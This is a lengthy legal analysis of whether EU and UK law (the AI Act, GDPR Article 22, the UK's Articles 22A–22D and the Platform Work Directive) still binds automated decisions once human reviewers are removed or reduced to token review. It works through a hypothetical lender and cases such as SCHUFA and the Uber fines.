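Researchers can also test for avoidance when a duty is repealed. Since July 2025, British mortgage firms have been able to talk to customers without triggering the general requirement to give advice. If firms had been keeping staff away from customers to avoid that requirement, sales that include a conversation but no advice should now become more common. If they don't, the firms probably had other reasons for selling through a website, such as the cost of call centres.

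California will soon provide a test of whether employers avoid duties by overstating human involvement, rather than by removing it. SmarterArticles (2026) reports in *No Robo Bosses Act* that from 1 July 2027, employers in the state who rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or fire someone must have a human corroborate its output. Employers might avoid this duty by adding reviewers who spend a few seconds on each case, or by claiming that the system was never the primary reason for a decision. To detect either, researchers would need to know how employers made these decisions before July 2027, including how long reviewers spent on each one.

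## Does the EU AI Act still bind a system with no human reviewer?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, still binds a system with no human reviewer if the system's purpose is on the Act's high-risk list. A deployer cannot take a system off this list by removing its reviewers. The deployer must still assign trained people to oversee the system, though in most cases they probably don't have to look at each decision. The main weakness is timing, since the duties for systems like the lender's start on 2 December 2027, and a private company's older system can stay outside them until someone significantly changes its design.

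### High-risk status follows purpose

Article 6(2) classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. One listed purpose is evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect financial fraud. The imaginary lender's scoring system is therefore high-risk whether staff read all 100,000 refusals a year or none.

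The European Commission reads the article the same way in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. It concludes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", and adds that a provider cannot make a system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A provider therefore cannot avoid high-risk classification by removing human reviewers or by adding a token review.

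A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission does not accept a disclaimer such as "not for credit decisions" in the terms of service if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. A lender that buys a general-purpose AI system and uses it to score applicants changes the system's purpose, so under Article 25(1) it takes on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's.

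The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission had apparently not published one by early December. The conclusion about human involvement is unlikely to change, because Article 6(2) refers only to the list, and the credit entry does not mention reviewers.

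### Four exemptions that depend on people

Human involvement matters more under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems on the list. The idea is that a system poses little risk if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. A provider can claim the exemption if the system meets any one of four conditions.

| Condition | Example | If the deployer removes the person |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Exemption lost if the sorting feeds into an automated decision |
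| (b) Improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Exemption lost, because there is no finished human work |
| (c) Detects departures from past decisions | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading | Exemption lost if the software then changes grades by itself |
| (d) Prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim | Exemption lost if the software also assesses the claim |

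The European Commission wants authorities to interpret all four conditions narrowly. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work. A system that improves human work may clarify a decision but must not change anyone's rights or financial position.

Only condition (c) mentions human review. Under it, the system must not replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review". The Commission takes "proper" to mean meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the software's findings together with the material behind the original decision. The software must also give information about each discrepancy, because a flag alone would give the reviewer little information to work with.

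Suppose a benefits office completes 10,000 eligibility checks by hand, and software then flags 300 that differ from past decisions. An official re-examines the 300 and corrects some of them. The software could be exempt. If the office dismisses the official and lets the software reverse all 300 decisions, it saves 50 hours of work at ten minutes a case, but the exemption no longer applies. The office may also have changed the system's intended purpose, in which case it takes on the provider's duties.

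The office might instead keep an official who confirms each reversal in three seconds. The requirement that human review be "proper" should rule this out, but somebody has to notice the problem. Providers assess their own systems, document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration form. Providers must still state which condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons. An authority can ask for the full assessment, while a claimant or journalist who searches the database will see only the conclusion. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the duties, it can fine the provider.

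The lender can't use these exemptions, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. A model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan does this. The same rule covers most systems that score job applicants or benefit claimants, so the exemptions matter mainly for office tools.

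The lender could try splitting its model into one part that extracts an applicant's income, another that sorts applicants into groups and a third that applies the cut-off. The European Commission would treat the parts as a single system if together they materially influence individual decisions. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

### What human oversight requires

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

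Article 14(4) lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
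- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender that automates everything and assigns nobody to oversee the system would breach this duty. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 14 or Article 26(2).

It did weaken a more general duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The lender still can't use an untrained supervisor, because Article 26(2) requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

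### Does someone have to look at every case?

On a strict reading of Articles 14 and 26, effective oversight requires a person to examine each refusal. On a looser reading, it requires only a supervisor who can stop or change any refusal, even if they don't examine them all.

The wording mostly favours the looser reading, that a person need not decide every case. Article 14(4) lists things people must be able to do, and a person can be able to override a refusal without considering whether to do so. Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people about the use of a listed system, covers systems that make decisions as well as those that help people make them. If a person had to decide every case, no lawful system could be one that makes decisions.

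Article 14(5) also suggests that the Act does not generally require a human to check each decision. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators evidently knew how to require such a check, but did so for only one entry in Annex III. A supporter of the stricter reading could reply that Article 14(5) only raises the number of reviewers from one to two. That may be so, but it would be odd for the Act to specify two reviewers here without stating a general requirement for one.

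The best argument for the stricter reading is that the power to override a decision can't help a wrongly refused applicant if the supervisor never hears about the case. The supervisor therefore needs some way to find problems, but that doesn't require reviewing every case. The supervisor could examine a sample, respond to complaints or look at refusals where the model's confidence was low. Article 14(4) also mentions reversing an output, so some correction after the event must be acceptable.

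A court would probably adopt the looser reading, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. Under that reading, the lender could dismiss its reviewers and keep a supervisor.

The two-person check doesn't apply to biometric verification, such as a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. A false match can do the most harm in these fields, since it may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Separate provisions still forbid police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone.

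Where the check does apply, two people must approve the match, and acting on it without them would be unlawful. The check is more open to token review, because the recitals, which explain the Act's articles, suggest that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. A log can show that two people clicked "confirm", but not that either of them compared the faces.

### How thin can supervision become?

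The Act sets no minimum for review time or the number of cases reviewed, so the limit has to come from words such as "effectively" and "authority". An arrangement clearly fails if it has no supervisor, or if the only supervisor is a clerk who can delay a refusal letter but has no real power to reverse the refusal.

Now suppose the lender appoints one trained supervisor with full authority. The system issues about 400 refusals each working day, so the supervisor would have roughly one minute for each. The lender could argue that the Act doesn't require a review of every refusal and that a minute for each is more than it has to provide. An authority could answer that a supervisor with 400 refusals a day lacks the "support" that Article 26(2) requires. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Act's text doesn't settle the dispute.

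The supervisor might do better by sampling. A random 2% sample is 2,000 refusals a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 333 hours and cost €13,333, compared with €667,000 for reviewing every refusal. Reviewers would find about 20 of the 1,000 errors a full review would find, and the other 980 applicants would stay refused.

Sampling is much better at finding faults that affect many people than errors in individual cases. The supervisor reads 40 refusals a week and normally finds an error every two or three weeks. If a broken data feed makes one refusal in ten wrong, the supervisor should find about four errors a week and would soon have good reason to stop the system. Catching such faults fits Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks. But sampling offers little protection to an applicant with an unusual income whom the model wrongly refuses when there is no wider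 fault.

A sampling scheme like this probably complies if the supervisor can also hear from applicants and stop the system. Compliance is doubtful if the supervisor only reads a monthly average, because an average doesn't show which output to override.

Whether light supervision breaches the Act may depend on the provider's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures and which deployers must follow under Article 26(1). An authority can easily show a breach if the instructions limit a supervisor to 60 cases a day and the lender assigns 400, but will find it hard if they only advise "appropriate oversight". Providers have a commercial reason to choose the vaguer wording, because lenders will prefer software that needs fewer staff. But providers can't leave oversight out altogether, because Article 14 requires them to identify suitable measures.

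Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine this division of duties in their 2025 article *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider has to enable supervisors to be aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls much of what causes it, including the workload and the pressure to finish quickly. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address these causes. They also see a problem with enforcement, since it is difficult to establish whether somebody was aware of a bias, and awareness may not prevent it. Even if a provider displays a warning and a lender follows the manual, the supervisor might still approve nearly everything.

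Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has approved such a standard and published its reference, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard would make compliance with Article 14 easier to judge. It would help less with Article 26, because a regulator could not use it to find out how busy the lender's supervisor is. It also has to suit systems as different as exam marking and border control, so it is unlikely to specify how many minutes a reviewer should spend on each case.

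Guidance from the Commission may fill this gap. The original Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on the provider's requirements, and the EU's 2026 amendment extended that requirement to the deployer's duties in Article 26, without setting a deadline for them. Member states must take the guidelines into account when they set penalties, so a clear statement about workload or sampling would carry some weight even though it wouldn't bind a court.

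### Uses that the list leaves out

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. In its draft, the European Commission includes ordinary loans and mortgages in the high-risk entry for credit, but excludes loans for leisure or travel, premium credit cards and borrowing to trade securities. It also excludes systems that only set prices. Systems for life and health insurance can be high-risk, but the insurance entry does not cover those for car and home insurance.

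A lender that financed only holidays could therefore use the same model with no human supervisor. But if the provider sold the model for both holiday loans and mortgages, the system would be high-risk. The provider would have to show that it intended the model solely for non-essential services, which makes it harder to avoid the duties by relabelling the product.

The credit entry also excludes systems that evaluate only a company's accounts. The Commission would apply the same exclusion when a system checks the creditworthiness of an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary, even though the owner could lose a great deal if the model is wrong.

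Some automated decisions don't involve AI as the Act defines it. An AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs, so simple software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the definition. Annex III covers AI used to decide whether to end someone's employment, but the system that Amazon's lawyer described in Baltimore may not be AI if it only counts warnings and prints a notice after the sixth, even though the worker is still dismissed. The lender could also replace its model with a fixed points table written by its staff, and might avoid the Act without changing many of its decisions. Its predictions would probably get worse, which makes this escape more expensive than dismissing reviewers.

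Meta's automated product reviews would probably also be outside Annex III, since they assess new features for risk, not individual people. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the Act's limits.

### AI-written news and the editor's click

Article 50(4) works in the opposite way from the high-risk rules, because human review removes a duty. A deployer that publishes text generated or altered by AI to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose AI's role. This duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

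This rule resembles Rule B in the lender example. A news site that removes its editors has to label its articles, but one that keeps them for token review might avoid the duty. Suppose a site produces 500 AI-written reports of council meetings a day and an editor spends three seconds approving each one. After 25 minutes of work, the site can claim that a human reviewed everything. The exemption has no word like "proper" to rule this out. A court could still decide that a three-second click isn't a review, but it would have to base that on its interpretation of the word "review" itself.

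The second condition gives readers some protection, because a publisher that has accepted editorial responsibility can less easily blame the software when an article defames someone. But a company can hold this responsibility, so no individual editor has to take on any risk. The condition also adds little burden for a publisher that would be legally responsible for its articles anyway.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro (2026) in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, which also reports that the Commission published guidelines on them on 20 July.

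### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

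A refused loan applicant could use this right whether or not the lender has human reviewers. The lender might argue that it, as deployer, took no decision because no employee reached a conclusion. A similar argument succeeded against Joseph Pintarich, but this one would probably fail because the lender chose the system, set the cut-off and sent the refusal in its own name, and the Act elsewhere refers to systems that make decisions. Still, the phrase "taken by the deployer" leaves slightly more room for the argument than an attribution rule would.

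The explanation required by Article 86 could also make limited human supervision more useful. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan mainly because they earn €900 a month, and they actually earn €1,900, the applicant can point out the mistake. The supervisor then has a specific reason to override the system, though Article 86 itself doesn't require the lender to reconsider the application.

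It is unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 yet. The EU did not postpone this article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before then, although a claimant could argue that Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III, not on the classification rules.

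### What a breach could cost

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and in 2026 the European Union extended this lower limit to somewhat larger companies.

Suppose the lender is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, so the maximum fine is €600,000. If it has a 5% chance of being caught without a supervisor in a given year, the expected fine is at most €30,000, compared with the €13,333 cost of checking a 2% sample. Minimal supervision is therefore cheaper than risking the fine, provided that the authority is willing to impose a fine close to the maximum. The lender still wouldn't have a financial reason to bring back ten-minute reviews of every refusal, which lose it €367,000 a year, but the Act probably doesn't require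 those.

Article 86 is not on the list of duties that carry this fine, and each member state sets its own penalty for refusing an explanation. But the Commission's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and there it can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group as the provider, so a lender that buys its software would normally answer to a national authority.

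### The lender before and after December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, saying that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as only partly applicable until 2028.

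If the lender dismisses its reviewers today, it breaches neither Article 14 nor Article 26. Other EU law may still apply, including the data protection rules on solely automated decisions.

The Act's treatment of older systems matters more than the postponement. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private companies have no such deadline. The amendment also clarifies that the relevant date is when the first copy went on the market or into service. If a provider lawfully sells the first copy of a scoring system in November 2027, a lender can buy another copy in 2029 without the duties applying, as long as the design is the same.

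This gives providers a reason to release systems early and then avoid changing them. For credit scoring the advantage may not last, because models become less accurate as the economy and applicants change. Retraining the same model on newer data might not count as a significant change, though, and the Act doesn't specify how much retraining would.

Removing the reviewers does not affect whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk, but it could end the exemption for an older system. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a "substantial modification", which includes a change of intended purpose. Intended purpose covers the conditions of use that the provider describes. If the instructions describe a tool that advises a loan officer, an authority could argue that using it to send refusals automatically is a new purpose. The lender would reply that the purpose is still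 to score applicants and that nobody has altered the software. Its position would be stronger if the system had always included an automatic mode.

If the lender installs a newly designed system in January 2028, the lender has to assign a trained supervisor, follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it uses AI. These duties are the same with or without reviewers, much like those under Rule C.

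The lender must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring. The assessment must describe how the lender will carry out human oversight and handle complaints, and the lender must notify the authority of the results. The European Commission announced a consultation on a questionnaire for the assessment in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

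If the lender starts with reviewers and removes them in 2029, it has to update the assessment, because its description of human oversight is no longer accurate. The lender doesn't need anyone's permission under the Act to make the change, but it would have to write down who, if anyone, now looks at the refusals, and an authority could ask to see that record.

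## What do European data and platform-work rules demand when no human decides?

Under the GDPR, a deployer that removes its last human reviewer takes on additional duties. Article 22 generally prohibits software from making important decisions alone, and if an exception applies, the person affected can usually demand that a human step in. For most decisions, Britain has replaced this prohibition with safeguards. The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, allowing only humans to suspend or close gig workers' accounts.

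### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22, part of the regulation's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision matters enough. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, the article applies when three things are true:

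- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
- it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An automatic loan refusal meets all three conditions, so if the imaginary lender dismisses its reviewers, all 100,000 refusals a year come under Article 22.

The word "right" suggests that an applicant has to object first, but the CJEU treats the article as a prohibition. The lender breaches it with the first automatic refusal, even if nobody complains, unless one of three exceptions applies:

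- the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The lender would probably choose the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary". But a lender whose staff read every refusal last year can't easily claim that it is unable to lend without automating them. If it relied on consent instead, people would have to be free to withhold it, so the lender would probably have to offer a human decision to anyone who said no.

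A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to include the same rights. A deployer can use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

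The deployer must also tell people that it makes decisions automatically, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, reports that the Court of Justice clarified in February 2025 that this phrase requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse.

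Under these rights, a human gets involved only if the person affected asks. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask, according to survey research the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026 (described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

### A score that is already the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a company refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the company negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data behind that information. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

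The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could otherwise circumvent Article 22. OQ would then be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one if it had decided nothing, and a bank that buys a score generally doesn't know how the agency produced it.

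This makes it much harder to escape Article 22 through token review. Suppose the lender buys its scores from an agency and keeps the clerk who clicks "approve" on each refusal. The agency has made the decision that Article 22 regulates before the clerk clicks, so the click can't take the process outside the article.

It is less certain that the ruling covers a lender that builds its own model. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved and that the bank lacked the information OQ wanted, but a lender with its own model has that information. Still, the main test, whether the score plays a determining role, makes equal sense with two parties. The Dutch government reads the judgment broadly. It told parliament that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated score, even if a human makes the final decision.

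Real human review can still take a process outside the article. A government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, reports the Dutch authority's advice that public bodies need no special law to use software that selects people for checks, if the selection has consequences for a person only after meaningful human intervention.

It is hard to say how much reliance on the software is too much. In the earlier example, reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case overturn 1,000 of the lender's 100,000 refusals, so 99% of the software's refusals stand. If a clerk only clicks to confirm each refusal, 100% stand. Both figures are "almost all", although only the reviewers are doing real work. A court therefore can't rely on the confirmation rate alone. It would also need to know whether the reviewers regularly approve applicants who have a low score and a good explanation for it. If they do,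 the score is not deciding those cases.

The ruling also puts credit agencies in an awkward position, because their duties depend on how their customers behave. An agency could make banks promise not to rely too heavily on its scores, but that wouldn't prove what the banks' staff do. SCHUFA also couldn't be confident that German law authorised its scoring. The referring court had serious doubts, partly because the relevant statute regulates the use of scores and not their production.

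Courts and regulators have since applied Article 22 to other companies. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' sites.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions that, according to the AP, involved no human at all. It is the largest penalty under Article 22 so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary of the AP's decision, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The AP handled the case because Uber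 has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The decision covers three kinds of deactivation:

- temporary, when software suspected a driver of fraud;
- temporary, when a driver's customer ratings were too low;
- permanent, when the ratings stayed low.

Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board says Uber has stopped the violations.

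Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Uber also said that it usually suspended drivers for suspected fraud only briefly, and never permanently closed their accounts without a human review.

For the temporary suspensions, this doesn't answer the AP's objection. CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the AP, describes a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process" in *Automated decisions* (2026). A human reviewer may restore the account the next day, but the driver has already lost a day's income. Review on request is also one of the safeguards that a deployer must offer when an exception permits an automated decision, so offering it doesn't make the decision a human one.

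Uber has better arguments on appeal than this suggests. It could argue that an hour-long suspension doesn't significantly affect a driver, or that it can't safely perform its contracts with drivers and passengers unless it stops suspected fraud at once. The first argument seems weak for someone suspended for a weekend. The second is more plausible for fraud than for low ratings, which are rarely urgent.

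The AP found that a computer sometimes permanently closed accounts with low ratings, while Uber says it never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and excludes all the drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud.

PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover. The legal maximum is 4%. Uber has appealed, and in October the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final court decision yet.

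An earlier Dutch case did depend on whether human review was merely token. Drivers sued Uber for closing their accounts, and the company replied that employees had reviewed the closures. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected this defence and found that the reviews were only a "symbolic act". According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had also told each driver that the closure was final, so they could not expect a better review later.

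### What makes involvement meaningful

The GDPR doesn't define how much a human has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities jointly said that the involvement must be more than "a token review". The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, added some detail in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and in final guidance that July. Together with SCHUFA and the Uber cases, this guidance suggests a five-part test.

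1. The human looks at the case before the decision takes effect. This was missing from Uber's temporary suspensions.
2. The human has the authority to overrule the software, as the AP's draft required according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.
3. The human weighs all the relevant factors, including some that the algorithm never received. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists this among the requirements of the final guidance.
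4. Working conditions allow a real assessment. The AP warns in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) about time pressure and systems that are hard to understand.
5. The outcome depends on the human's assessment and not mainly on the score, which follows from SCHUFA.

The lender's clerk may pass the first part but fails at least the third and fourth. A trained reviewer with plenty of time also fails if the screen shows only the credit score, because there is nothing else to weigh. The third part is probably the most useful to an investigator, who can check what information reviewers had without guessing how hard they thought about it.

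A regulator's guidance doesn't bind the courts, and no single judgment has adopted all five parts. But the GDPR requires a deployer to be able to demonstrate that its use of personal data is lawful, so a lender that claims its refusals are human decisions should have records to support this. Logs showing that a clerk cleared 1,200 cases in an hour would undermine that claim.

A deployer that fails the test has paid for a reviewer and is still subject to the prohibition, so deployers have good reason either to review properly or to automate openly under an exception. That incentive is much weaker if regulators rarely check. According to figures cited by PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

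A more basic objection to the test is that meeting it may not improve decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that adding a human is not in itself a safeguard. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that EU law doesn't make clear what human intervention is for. It might be meant to correct errors, or just to make somebody accountable. If the purpose is to correct errors, a regulator should care most about how many wrong decisions reviewers catch, and none of the test's five parts measures that.

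### Britain permits more automation

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act, in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. The old prohibition now applies mainly to sensitive data.

- Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
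- Article 22C contains the safeguards, which are much the same as the EU's.
- Article 22D lets ministers adjust these rules.

For other data, a British deployer no longer has to fit its decision into one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it can rely on its own legitimate interests, which are usually easier to show than contractual necessity. A platform in Uber's position could suspend a British driver automatically if it explained the decision and gave the driver a way to reach a human who could reverse it.

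This does make full automation more attractive to the lender. Suppose 4% of refused applicants contest the decision and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each case. At €40 an hour, the reviews cost about €53,000 a year. If one in ten of the contested refusals was wrong, the lender recovers 400 customers worth €120,000 in total, for a net gain of about €67,000. Reviewing every refusal for ten minutes would lose it €367,000. Glancing at every refusal for one minute would earn it €53,000, but that probably isn't meaningful involvement, so the lender would have to provide the safeguards anyway.

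The lender therefore does best by automating every decision and answering complaints. This also serves the 400 applicants who complain successfully, since complaints direct the reviewers' time to the people most likely to have been wronged. But a full review would have caught 1,000 errors, and the other 600 applicants stay refused because they never complained. The same calculation applies in the EU, except that the lender must first show that an exception applies, and may fail.

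Lenders could already argue that automated decisions were necessary for a contract, so for them the new law mostly removes a legal risk. It makes a bigger difference to organisations that have no contract with the person and no realistic way to get consent.

British courts also don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the EU court decided it after Brexit. A credit agency could therefore argue in Britain that it only supplies information and that the bank decides. The requirement to consider profiling should help a claimant show that the bank's decision lacks meaningful human involvement, but it doesn't make the agency's score a decision.

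### The EU's proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU has considered a similar change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital rules. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that a deployer may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

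That last change would mostly solve the lender's problem with the word "necessary", because the lender could rely on the contract exception even though its staff once did the same work by hand. It would still have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the proposal had not changed Article 22 by mid-October, when Rijo described the three exceptions as current law. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, which prints the official text, also lists the article as in force in the EU and repealed in the UK. For now, the lender would be taking a risk if it dismissed its reviewers in the EU and hoped the law would change.

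### A human must close the account

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. Its best-known provisions help them claim employment status, but it also regulates management by algorithm. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do something equally damaging, "shall be taken by a human being".

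There is no exception for contracts or consent. The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It must protect these people from dismissal for doing that job. The platform must give a worker who loses an account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks.

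Uber's temporary suspensions would clearly break this rule, however brief, because the directive requires a human to decide any suspension. The arguments about significance and contractual necessity that Uber might use under Article 22 would not help it.

But a directive generally binds private companies only once a country has put it into national law. The deadline was 2 December 2026, and many countries were behind. In August, Szabová described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to start on 1 January 2027, a month late (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

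If a country is late, the European Commission can take it to court, but in the meantime a suspended driver will probably have to rely on Article 22. National laws may also differ. *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that the directive sets minimum standards and leaves most of the implementation to member states.

### Forbidding removal or attaching a price to it

| Rule | Can the deployer take every human out of the decision? | Does a clerk who only clicks change anything? |
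|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under the contract, law or consent exception | No, the prohibition still applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually, with safeguards | No, the safeguards are still due |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | No, if the decision suspends or closes a worker's account | Unsettled |

When a law allows full automation but requires safeguards for it, a lender can compare the cost of answering complaints with the cost of human reviewers and lawfully choose the cheaper option. If the law bans full automation, the lender can avoid paying reviewers only by breaking the law. A ban also protects people who would never complain, such as a driver who doesn't know that software closed their account.

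A ban on automatic suspensions also has drawbacks. Suppose software detects at 3 a.m. that someone has stolen a driver's account and is using it to pick up passengers. Under the directive, the software can't suspend the account, even if an employee would review the suspension in the morning. The platform needs someone on duty all night, which a company like Uber can afford more easily than a small courier firm. British law allows the automatic suspension and gives the driver a way to challenge it, which seems better in this case.

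A ban can also encourage token review. A platform that finds human reviewers too expensive cannot lawfully do without them, so it may hire a clerk to click "suspend" 1,000 times a day. A British lender in the same position has little reason to pretend, because it can automate if it provides the safeguards. Article 10(5) does not include the word "meaningful", so the platform could argue that the clerk knows what each click does and has therefore taken a decision. The majority in Pintarich's case might have accepted a similar argument. A court could answer that the directive also requires overseers to have real competence and authority, and that the rule would achieve nothing if a click were enough. I think the second argument is stronger, but national legislators could settle the matter by writing "after a meaningful assessment" into their own laws.

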